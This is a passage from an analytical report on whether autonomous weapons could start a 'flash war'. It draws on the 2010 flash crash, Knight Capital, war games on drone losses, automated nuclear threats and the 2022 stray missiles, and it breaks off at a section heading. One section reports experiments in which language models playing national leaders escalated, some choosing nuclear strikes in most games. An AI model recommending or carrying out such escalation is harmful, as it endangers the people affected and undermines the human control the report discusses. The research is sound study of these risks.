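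The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long. At 2:41 they began reselling the contracts. They traded nearly 140,000 in about four minutes, which pushed up the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The high volume that afternoon didn't mean, as it often does, that there were plenty of buyers.

The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Then, in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7%, and offers to buy fell to less than 1% of the morning's level.

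As far as the regulators could tell, none of these programs had malfunctioned. The fund had chosen a program poorly suited to a volatile market, but the program followed its instructions. Most of the damage came from how the programs affected each other.

### Five seconds without trades

At 2:45:28 an automatic safety system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange filled no orders, according to IFM (2011), a training institute for the futures industry.

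When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with letting buyers return. The company had an interest in saying so, but the regulators reached much the same conclusion.

The pause worked because other traders were willing to buy again afterward. The original seller, the fund's program, kept selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, while the price was going up.

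The prices of individual shares swung more widely. Many firms' trading systems shut off automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. A significant number withdrew from the market altogether. So few buyers and sellers were left that orders were filled at placeholder prices nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

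Pauses therefore had opposite effects in the two markets. The exchange paused every E-Mini trader at once, so nobody lost by waiting. The firms that stopped trading shares did so separately, and each one that left made trading harder for the rest.

The cause of the crash is still disputed. CME Group objected that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included "spoofing", which means placing orders with the plan of canceling them, and Sarao had placed thousands of E-Mini orders just before the crash. If his orders contributed to the crash, the programs were partly reacting to deliberate deception, which a military rival would have even more reason to attempt.

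### Knight Capital fails alone

Two years later, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market, but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

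The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and nobody had tested the function since. On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending new orders for each of them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made roughly 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

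Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building up, but their monitoring screen was not linked to an automatic halt, and the firm had no clear rule about when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

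Knight's orders moved the prices of dozens of stocks, but its loss did not require a particular reaction from other firms' programs. The military equivalent is a single weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets, the danger Scharre measures as damage potential. A flash war is closer to the 2010 crash, because it requires at least two sides whose systems trigger each other.

Knight's experience is still relevant to how quickly people could stop such a war. Its staff were at work, knew that something was badly wrong and had every reason to stop the trading, yet it went on for 45 minutes. Seeing the problem might not help an officer on the loop much without a working stop command and a clear understanding of when to use it.

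### The case for a flash war

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre compares markets with battlefields. He notes that regulators can halt trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly, but nobody can halt a battle in the same way. His 2018 book, *Army of None*, has a part on flash war, although in an interview with 80,000 Hours he raised the idea as a question rather than a prediction.

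The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft identification experiment, studied the danger in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which describes his talk of the same name, he concentrates on two features of autonomous weapons: they may operate faster, and people may have less control over what they do in battle. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, add the problem of how two sides' programs would interact. Put together, the argument has five premises:

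1. Rival states deploy automated weapons near each other, and each side's weapons react to what the other's do.
2. Neither side can test its software against the other's.
3. Each side gains by reacting faster, which puts pressure on both to take people out of the decision.
4. The weapons exchange attacks faster than people can understand and correct them.
5. No outside authority can halt both sides at once.

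Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of drones facing each other during a crisis. The drones' software must respond to any sign of attack within a fraction of a second. A sudden movement, a malfunction, or a glint of sunlight like the one that probably fooled the Soviet satellite in 1983 could then start the shooting.

Altmann and Sauer use the example of two Amazon booksellers to show that programs can push each other to absurd results. In 2011, the sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million, when one of the sellers noticed. The increase took weeks, so speed was not the problem. Neither seller was monitoring the prices, and apparently neither had considered what the other's program would do.

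The pressure to act quickly is easier to document. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that his country would delegate lethal authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he also admitted that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

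Altmann and Sauer contrast international politics, which lacks an outside authority, with the stock exchange, where everyone has to follow the same rules. The pause in trading during the 2010 crash came from one exchange's own safety system. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers set up by the monitoring authorities with stopping the crash, but none of the market-wide circuit breakers tripped that day. Their contrast still holds, because every E-Mini order had to pass through that exchange, and two navies have no comparable system between them.

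### Do the replies grow?

The five premises would lead to a flash war only if each reply also tended to be stronger than the one before, which speed alone does not ensure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's and B's boats exchange fire every 2 seconds and that officers stop them after 60 seconds. That allows 60 ÷ 2 = 30 exchanges. If each exchange is *r* times as intense as the last, then after *n* exchanges the fighting is *r*ⁿ times as intense as it was at the start. The last column shows the result if the boats exchange fire every second instead.

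| Strength of each exchange compared with the last | After 30 exchanges | After 60 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 237 times the starting level | about 56,000 times |
| The same | the starting level | the starting level |
| 0.9 times | about 4% of the starting level | about 0.2% |

Speed makes the fighting more intense only if each reply is larger than the last. In that case, doubling the speed turns a minute of very heavy fighting into one that would require more weapons than any fleet has. If the replies are shrinking, doubling the speed only makes the fighting die down sooner.

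Speed can still increase the total damage when each reply is only as strong as the last, because 60 exchanges of the same strength destroy more than 30. If each reply did 0.9 times the damage of the one before, the whole series could never do more than ten times the damage of the first attack, but that would still be a disaster if the first attack sank a frigate.

The 2010 crash fits this description fairly well. For several minutes, each round of selling led to more selling. After the five-second pause, the programs could trade as quickly as before and the fund was still selling, but prices rose because traders responded differently.

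Whether a military confrontation grows depends partly on how each side programs its weapons. If a boat fires one missile for each missile that hits its own side, and one missile in ten misses, each exchange will be about 10% smaller than the last. But a commander who expects to lose all his drones in the next attack may program them to launch everything at the first sign of an attack. Altmann and Sauer call this a "use-them-or-lose-them" situation, and it would make replies grow very fast.

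A single cheap drone can wait before returning fire because it has no instinct to preserve itself, and supporters of autonomous weapons argue that this could make machines more patient than people. But a commander may be much less willing to risk losing the entire swarm, especially if nothing else is protecting his ships.

### Missiles take time and run out

Trading programs can complete thousands of deals in a second, but a missile has to fly to its target. At 300 metres a second, it takes 100 seconds to travel 30 kilometres. If A's boats fired back only after being hit, the two sides could not exchange fire every 2 seconds at that range, and officers would have time to intervene.

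This objection is weaker if the weapons react to launches. B's sensors might detect A's missile as it leaves the boat, and B's launchers could fire back while it is still in the air. Both sides could then fire most of their missiles before the first one landed. The flight time would delay the damage, but it would help the officers only if they could still divert or destroy the missiles.

Ammunition sets a firmer limit. Suppose each of A's twelve boats carries eight missiles, and A fires one missile in the first exchange and 1.2 times as many in each one after that. A would use all 96 missiles in a little over 30 seconds, well before the officers' halt at 60 seconds, so this fleet could not reach the 237-fold growth in the table. The exchange would end when the launchers were empty, but only after A had fired all its missiles at B.

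Markets also have a source of stability that battles may lack, because low prices attract buyers who expect to profit from a recovery. Heavy losses can lead a government to stop fighting, but they can just as easily lead it to retaliate. The exchanges also cancelled the worst trades after the 2010 crash, while deaths in battle are irreversible.

### From a clash to a war

After a minute of shooting between boats, leaders would still have to decide whether to send aircraft, bomb ports or mobilise troops, and most of those decisions take hours or days. Blainey's argument that wars begin with deliberate choices applies here, as does Lebow's finding that accidents rarely cause serious crises. On this view, a so-called flash war would be a brief battle, and would become a war only if leaders chose to escalate.

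Those who believe in the danger can reply that the battle changes the choice a government faces. A government that has lost one frigate can call it an accident and ask for an explanation. If it has lost a dozen ships in a minute, its public may demand revenge, and the surviving commanders may fear that the rest of the fleet is next. The original error would also be harder to find among hundreds of later shots, most of them fired by A's and B's weapons working as intended.

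Time to decide seems to have helped in the past. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists decision times of several hours among the things that kept smaller Cold War conflicts from turning into a direct war between the great powers. A president deciding whether to invade would still have those hours, but fast weapons could leave him facing a much worse situation.

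So the argument is strong for a short, violent clash that nobody chose, but weaker for a long war. War games such as RAND's are a better way to study whether leaders would retaliate after such a clash than a stock market crash is, because that depends on how people behave.

### Would armed forces give up control?

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that armed forces would hand over decisions as readily as the argument assumes. His article is mainly about nuclear weapons, but much of the reasoning applies more widely. Military organisations do not want weapons with large safety flaws, because such weapons do not work. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, because they want to control how a conflict develops. The American military has been slow to use AI in critical systems partly because these systems are difficult to test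 fully.

Even thorough testing is an incomplete answer, because A tests its boats against its own idea of how B's will behave, and that idea may be wrong. Altmann and Sauer say it is technically impossible to work out every result of such an encounter in advance. But A can limit the worst results without predicting them all, for example by allowing each boat to fire only two missiles before it needs new permission. That limit would hold whatever B's software does.

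The Patriot also counts against Horowitz's optimism. The US Army had early doubts about automatic mode but made it the default because it valued stopping missiles more than keeping control.

Horowitz himself mentions two groups of states that may find automation more attractive. A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to accept a risky system that responds quickly than a state that is confident it could still retaliate. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. Autocratic rulers may also prefer machines to soldiers whose loyalty they doubt, so their desire for control could lead them to automate.

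Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when people are enthusiastic enough about a system to deploy it but engineers have not yet made it reliable. Users then trust it too much, which encourages automation bias. Later they may trust it too little, perhaps after accidents, and their confidence matches what the system can do only after they gain experience with it. This is a theory about a typical pattern, and he acknowledges that there is too little evidence to say how AI will affect nuclear stability.

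### Can faster machines leave more time?

Detecting an attack faster does not force leaders to respond faster. Horowitz points out that if software recognises a missile launch a minute sooner, leaders have an extra minute to consider whether it is real and what to do.

Leaders may not use the time, however. Horowitz also describes how a faster conventional war could make a government fear defeat before it has had time to think. It might respond by planning to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or by authorizing lower-ranking commanders in advance to use them. This pressure also makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgements. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has warned that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose sooner as well as win sooner.

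Faster warning therefore helps most in a crisis that is already fairly stable. A government that expects to lose its fleet will probably use the extra minute to launch its missiles.

### Where a flash war is most plausible

Cyber operations fit the argument best. Computer attacks have almost no travel time, and a program can repeat one without using up ammunition. Defenders also have good reasons to automate their response, and Work named cyber warfare among the few areas where the United States would delegate authority to machines. But a cyber attack often needs a weakness the attacker has found in advance, and the defender may fix it after the first use. Many such exchanges would also kill nobody. The larger danger is that an automated attack could spread into systems a rival needs for its nuclear forces. Horowitz notes that some states mix their conventional and nuclear command systems,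 so an attack on one could threaten the other.

Defences against missiles and mortar shells, such as the Patriot, can already fire automatically. They are fairly unlikely to cause this kind of escalation as long as they shoot only at incoming fire, because intercepting it gives the other side no new attack to respond to. Altmann and Sauer mention that some advanced systems can also automatically target the source of the fire. If both sides had such systems, each response could trigger another. Whether a weapon only intercepts a shell or also attacks the gun that fired it may matter more for escalation than whether the weapon is autonomous.

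Swarms could bring many weapons so close together that travel time would matter little. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated 103 small Perdix drones that coordinated their flight and made collective decisions, but the demonstration did not involve combat. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms also make it more attractive to attack first, because they are cheap, put few soldiers at risk and are hard to defend against. That would weaken crisis stability even if the software never made a mistake. But they accept that the escalation they describe would not occur if only one side had such weapons, since the other side could not react as fast.

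The argument for a flash war is weakest for long-range weapons and for states that could retaliate after any attack. In the patrol boat case, A's boat fired once and B had only a crewed frigate nearby. For a flash war to start, B would have needed an automated force within range, with orders to shoot back.

### A trading pause for weapons

After the 2010 crash, American regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any major stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. A similar pause is attractive for weapons, but armed forces would have to change it considerably. Five seconds was enough for E-Mini traders because willing buyers were already connected to the exchange, whereas officers who need to reach a rival by telephone would need much longer.

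A state could begin by limiting how many attacks its own weapons can make before they must stop until an officer gives new permission. In the example where the fighting grows with each exchange, stopping after five exchanges would hold it to about two and a half times its starting level. The UN expert group's 2025 draft included similar limits on numbers, time and area. A force that stops shooting gives the other side less to react to, so it does not automatically make things worse for everyone else, unlike the firms that withdrew from the stock market in 2010.

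A limit is risky because the other side may continue after A's boats stop. A rival that knew the limit could send decoys until A's boats stopped firing, then attack them. A limit is therefore easier to accept on counter-attacks than on intercepting incoming missiles. A could let its boats defend themselves without a fixed limit but require an officer's approval before they fire at another ship.

The United Nations University recommends what it calls deliberate friction, including extra validation steps in strategic planning and nuclear command, and limits on how quickly AI models can update without human oversight. The recommendation addresses systems that predict an attack, respond to their own prediction and then treat the rival's reaction as confirmation. Extra checks would be more practical for an intelligence system than for a gun that has three seconds to stop a missile.

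Agreements between rivals could do more, because both sides would pause. Altmann and Sauer consider a deal among the leading military powers to restrict encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. They doubt that states would accept losing military capability, and prefer a complete ban on autonomous weapons. Horowitz favours a more modest agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, with a forum where states would share information about how they deploy them.

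A restriction written into software would be hard to check, because it is not visible from outside and the owner could remove it minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest secure recorders that store sensor data and every command between the weapon and its operators, for an international body to examine after a suspected violation. In the patrol boat case, a recorder might let A show B within hours, instead of days, that nobody had ordered the shot, though it would not stop an exchange in progress.

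Trading pauses have not completely solved the problem even in markets. According to Encyclopedia.pub, another flash crash on 24 August 2015 showed that the rules introduced after 2010 were inadequate. Regulators could study that failure and change the rules again because they had access to the trading records and authority over every exchange involved. Rival armed forces would have to learn from a failed pause without sharing most of their data, and possibly while still fighting.

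## War games and drone losses: does removing people raise the risk?

A government's decision to retaliate for a lost aircraft or ship may depend on whether anyone was on board. The results of two studies seem to conflict on what happens when machines replace crews. Both used war games, in which people play leaders or commanders in an invented crisis. When RAND, an American research organisation, ran a game with large numbers of autonomous systems on both sides, the conflict escalated to a mass missile attack. In a set of games that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran, teams that lost a drone reacted much more mildly than teams that lost a crewed plane.

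### RAND's game

RAND called its study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), exploratory. The game set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future East Asia. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had crews on important vessels. The United States and Japan mostly did the reverse, with people making the decisions and machines doing much of the work at sea. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, published an account of the moves:

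1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system advising its commanders. The carrier is not very modern, so this has little effect.
2. The United States and Japan hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to work fully autonomously. China only watches.
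3. On its AI's instructions, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans cannot see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship is sunk.
5. The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sink a crewed Chinese submarine, which causes the first deaths.
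6. China launches a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets. Both suffer damage and casualties and withdraw out of range, and China declares victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the Foundation's account gives more support to two other causes: the Americans did not understand what an AI-directed blockade was meant to achieve, and China may have thought it safe to attack ships and aircraft with nobody on board. The most serious steps, sinking the submarine and firing on the fleets, look like deliberate retaliation. The account describes no clearly unintended engagement, so the game is weak evidence for a flash war.

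The players also changed the autonomy settings on their systems to show resolve, much as state A does when it switches its patrol boats to automatic. Such a signal can easily fail. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

RAND thought the mix of people and machines strongly affected the risk of escalation. It judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. Its reasoning was that people can hold back, and that no one dies when a machine is lost. This is plausible, but one game cannot confirm it, because the two sides had different aims as well as different mixes, and China was trying to change the existing order. The safer mix also had a drawback, since it left the United States and Japan reacting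 while China chose when to escalate.

RAND recommended more games with other scenarios, and the Foundation warned that the outcome of any war game depends on who plays it.

### The same shootdown, with and without a crew

For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams of three to five, which each played the same short war game. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a senior American commander on a crisis between two fictional countries, Dakastan and Katunia. Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a US ally. The scenario was the same for every team except that four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

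None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the other teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." The teams that chose strikes still tried to limit them. One picked a single missile site, and another picked military hangars to reduce the risk of killing anyone.

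Seven games is a small sample, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whatever kind of aircraft they had lost, the random draw had only a 1 in 35 chance of giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three.

Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar story to 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths cannot explain the whole difference. Officers seem to treat an attack on a crew as more serious even if everyone survives.

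His players were from the American military, and an elected leader might worry more about public anger. They also faced a script instead of an opponent who could respond. The drone was remotely piloted, so the games tested the effect of removing the pilot from the aircraft, but not the effect of autonomy.

Lin-Greenberg compares two real incidents that are almost as neatly matched as the scenarios in the war games. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, so Russia may have been responding to both.

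### The Global Hawk and the Reaper

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tensions were already high because President Donald Trump had withdrawn from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead.

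Trump said there had been nobody in the drone and that a crew "would have made a big, big difference". This is good evidence for Lin-Greenberg's argument, because the person who made the decision gave the same reason for it. The World (2022) goes further and credits the lack of a crew with keeping the shootdown from starting a wider war, which is harder to know. Trump did order the strike at first, so the lack of a crew did not prevent that dangerous decision, although it probably helped to reverse it.

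The 2023 case fits Lin-Greenberg's finding but is a weaker test of it. A Russian fighter tried to dump fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and collided with it. The United States lost the drone but did not retaliate with force. However, Washington had strong reasons to avoid fighting Russia whatever it had lost. The 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane didn't lead to fighting either, though both aircraft had people aboard.

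### When a machine does the killing

The RAND and Lin-Greenberg results mostly describe different events. Lin-Greenberg asked what a state does after it loses a machine. In the patrol boat case, a machine kills nine of B's sailors, so B is in the position of the teams that lost a crewed plane. Lin-Greenberg's results therefore give no reason to expect restraint from B.

If B replies by sinking the uncrewed boat that fired, A loses a machine and nobody dies, so A's leaders might accept the loss and stop. Had the boat carried a crew, A would have its own dead to avenge. But many people in B may think sinking one boat is too weak a response to nine deaths.

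The RAND game only partly fits Lin-Greenberg's argument. The largest attack came after China lost a crewed submarine, as he would expect. But the United States and Japan had sunk that submarine after losing only uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Lin-Greenberg does expect restraint to weaken if a rival keeps destroying drones. By then, China was also threatening Japan's shipping, which mattered far more than a few aircraft.

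Neither study tested whether a government finds it harder to forgive a killing by a machine than the same killing by a person. B might find it harder, because it has no gunner to blame and still has eleven other boats to fear. But B may be less angry if it believes no human chose to kill its sailors.

### Taking more chances with machines

If losing a drone matters little to states, they may send drones where they would not send a pilot, and rivals may be more willing to shoot at them. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make it politically easier to use force because they seem less risky to the side that owns them. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this. In an earlier version of his paper (2018), he argued that drones lead states to use force more often but help to limit escalation once a crisis has begun. He also reports a separate war game in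 which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

The Forge calls this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take greater risks when they do not bear the consequences. In its view, both American losses fit this pattern: Iran fired at the Global Hawk partly because it expected a mild response, and Russian commanders probably expected the same with the Reaper. According to CNAS (2024), the manoeuvres over the Black Sea would have broken a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

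The Forge considers Iran's judgement in 2019 a mistake because it provoked a strike order and then a cyberattack. Iran might disagree, since it destroyed an expensive aircraft without being bombed, which is roughly what it seems to have expected, although it came within an hour of being bombed.

On 10 February 2018, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down. Israel then struck the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel responded by attacking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. According to The Forge, Iran would probably not have sent a crewed aircraft on such a mission. If so, using a drone made the first step easier to take, and people were soon in danger anyway. Israel then responded more heavily to the loss of a crewed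 jet, as Lin-Greenberg would expect.

Drones could lower the risk of escalation in each incident and still raise the total risk if rivals attack them more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of attacks on crewed aircraft led to serious fighting and 1% of attacks on drones did. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones would then make serious fighting less common only if rivals attacked the drones less than five times as often. Nobody has good figures for how often either kind of attack leads to serious fighting, or for how much more often rivals would attack drones.

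Autonomous weapons might also affect the decision to go to war. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, used a mathematical model of two major powers in conflict over a third country. It identified three ways such weapons could make war more likely: improving the chance of winning, making war cheaper and increasing the political rewards of fighting. None of these effects is certain. The dissertation also tested opinion in Russia and found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on public support for a military intervention. This is some evidence against the idea that people will back a war more readily if machines fight it.

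### Automated nuclear threats

A government may also take people out of a decision to make a threat more convincing. A rival may doubt that any leader would start a nuclear war, but a computer will follow its program even if the result is suicidal. This is an extreme form of what James Fearon calls "tying hands".

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the idea in survey experiments, which they first described in *Out of the Loop* (2025) and published as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version he decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack.

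| Who took part | Did the automated threat seem likelier to be carried out? | Did it make people less willing to defy Putin? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 UK Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, support for defying him fell by about 9 points |

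The first group read that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second group, which made the difference between the two threats less stark. This may explain why one effect faded in that group.

The result for the MPs is odd because they became less willing to defy Putin even though they didn't think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down.

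These findings give leaders a reason to accept a system that could start a war by mistake. The system would help them during a crisis, but the danger would remain for as long as it was switched on. A false alarm like the one in 1983 could set it off, with no one like Stanislav Petrov to doubt the warning. But the experiment probably overstates the benefit, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was active. A real government would often have to guess whether a rival was bluffing.

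In the first experiment, the public also thought an accidental nuclear launch was more than 13 percentage points more likely under the automated system. The MPs saw no clear difference. If people expect machines to fail, A might find it a little easier to persuade B's public that its patrol boat fired in error, but B's leaders could be harder to convince. Nobody has tested whether the result holds for conventional weapons.

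### War games with language models

Researchers have also let language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 days and chose from 27 kinds of action. All five models escalated. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Those models are several generations old.

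Simple changes can make language models escalate less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%. Some escalation remained in both cases, and larger models may respond differently.

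The results from 2026 are mixed. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of 21 games (95%), according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. King's College London (2026) gave the same percentage but described the models as threatening nuclear strikes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes that the models sometimes reduced the violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew.

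In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by contrast, AI players twice found a way out of a border crisis between nuclear powers. The players used nuclear weapons only after one side was explicitly instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation, but they ran each of their three versions only a few times.

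Other work also suggests that instructions strongly affect how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland. Prompts that emphasised coercion made all eight escalate more, while prompts that emphasised norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

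Models are not always more aggressive than people. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan war game in which the human team kept escalating against China, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

All these experiments concern advice or high-level decisions, not the behaviour of a weapon. A chatbot's recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it. The software on A's patrol boat has a much narrower job. It determines whether a radar signal comes from an attacker and then fires or holds fire, without assessing whether a war would be worth fighting. How readily a model recommends nuclear strikes is therefore poor evidence of how often such software will misidentify a frigate as a threat.

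The experiments are more relevant to what happens after the shot, if B's staff ask a model how to respond. They also apply to the AI in RAND's game that sent one destroyer to blockade one port, since it was choosing a strategy and had no weapon of its own. The difference between choosing a strategy and controlling weapons would shrink if a navy let a language model direct a whole fleet of armed boats, because the model's advice would become orders without an officer's approval.

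## Two stray missiles in 2022 and the agreements for containing incidents

In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile came down in Pakistan by mistake, and that November a stray air defence missile killed two people in Poland. Neither missile was an autonomous weapon, but Pakistan and Poland each had to decide how to respond to a strike they could not yet explain. Neither country retaliated, but some of the reasons for their restraint would probably no longer apply if autonomous weapons made many mistaken attacks at once.

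### An Indian missile lands in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, although Pakistan's military said this one was unarmed. The missile has a range of 300 to 500 kilometres and could reach Islamabad from northern India, according to Aaj News' *India sacks three officers for accidentally launching missile into Pakistan in March*.

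Pakistan's military announced the next day that its air defences had detected the missile over India at 6.43 p.m., and that it had turned towards Pakistan and hit the ground near the town of Mian Channu at 6.50. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) put the crash site about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan, where the missile damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody.

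Pakistan therefore knew within minutes where the missile had come from, but it waited two days for India to explain the launch. India's defence ministry then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The ministry called the incident deeply regrettable and ordered an inquiry. Pakistan had already made the flight public by then.

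The two countries had a hotline between senior army officers, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan, Bloomberg reported that month. A 2005 agreement required them to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but it did not cover cruise missiles or accidental launches.

In August the Indian inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. They included a group captain and the commander of the BrahMos unit, according to ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile* (2022). India had first blamed the equipment, and the change of explanation gave Pakistan a reason to doubt its account, though equipment and human error may both have played a part. Pakistan, which had asked for a joint investigation, rejected the inquiry's findings.

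### Why Pakistan held back

*India sacks 3 for accidentally launching missile into Pakistan in March*, a Reuters report published by Dawn, linked Pakistan's calm response to the lack of casualties. The launch also made little sense as an attack, since a country starting a war would be unlikely to begin by firing one unarmed missile at a provincial town. Stanislav Petrov similarly thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. Pakistan also lost nothing by waiting, because its forces were intact.

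Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India in response but stopped because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. If that is right, the tracking data identified India as the source and also gave Pakistan a reason to suspect an accident before India admitted one.

The timing was also lucky, because India and Pakistan had renewed a ceasefire in Kashmir a year earlier. The same missile would have been much harder to dismiss as an accident during the week in February 2019 when their air forces struck across the line that divides the region and Pakistan shot down an Indian jet.

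### A missile falls on a Polish village

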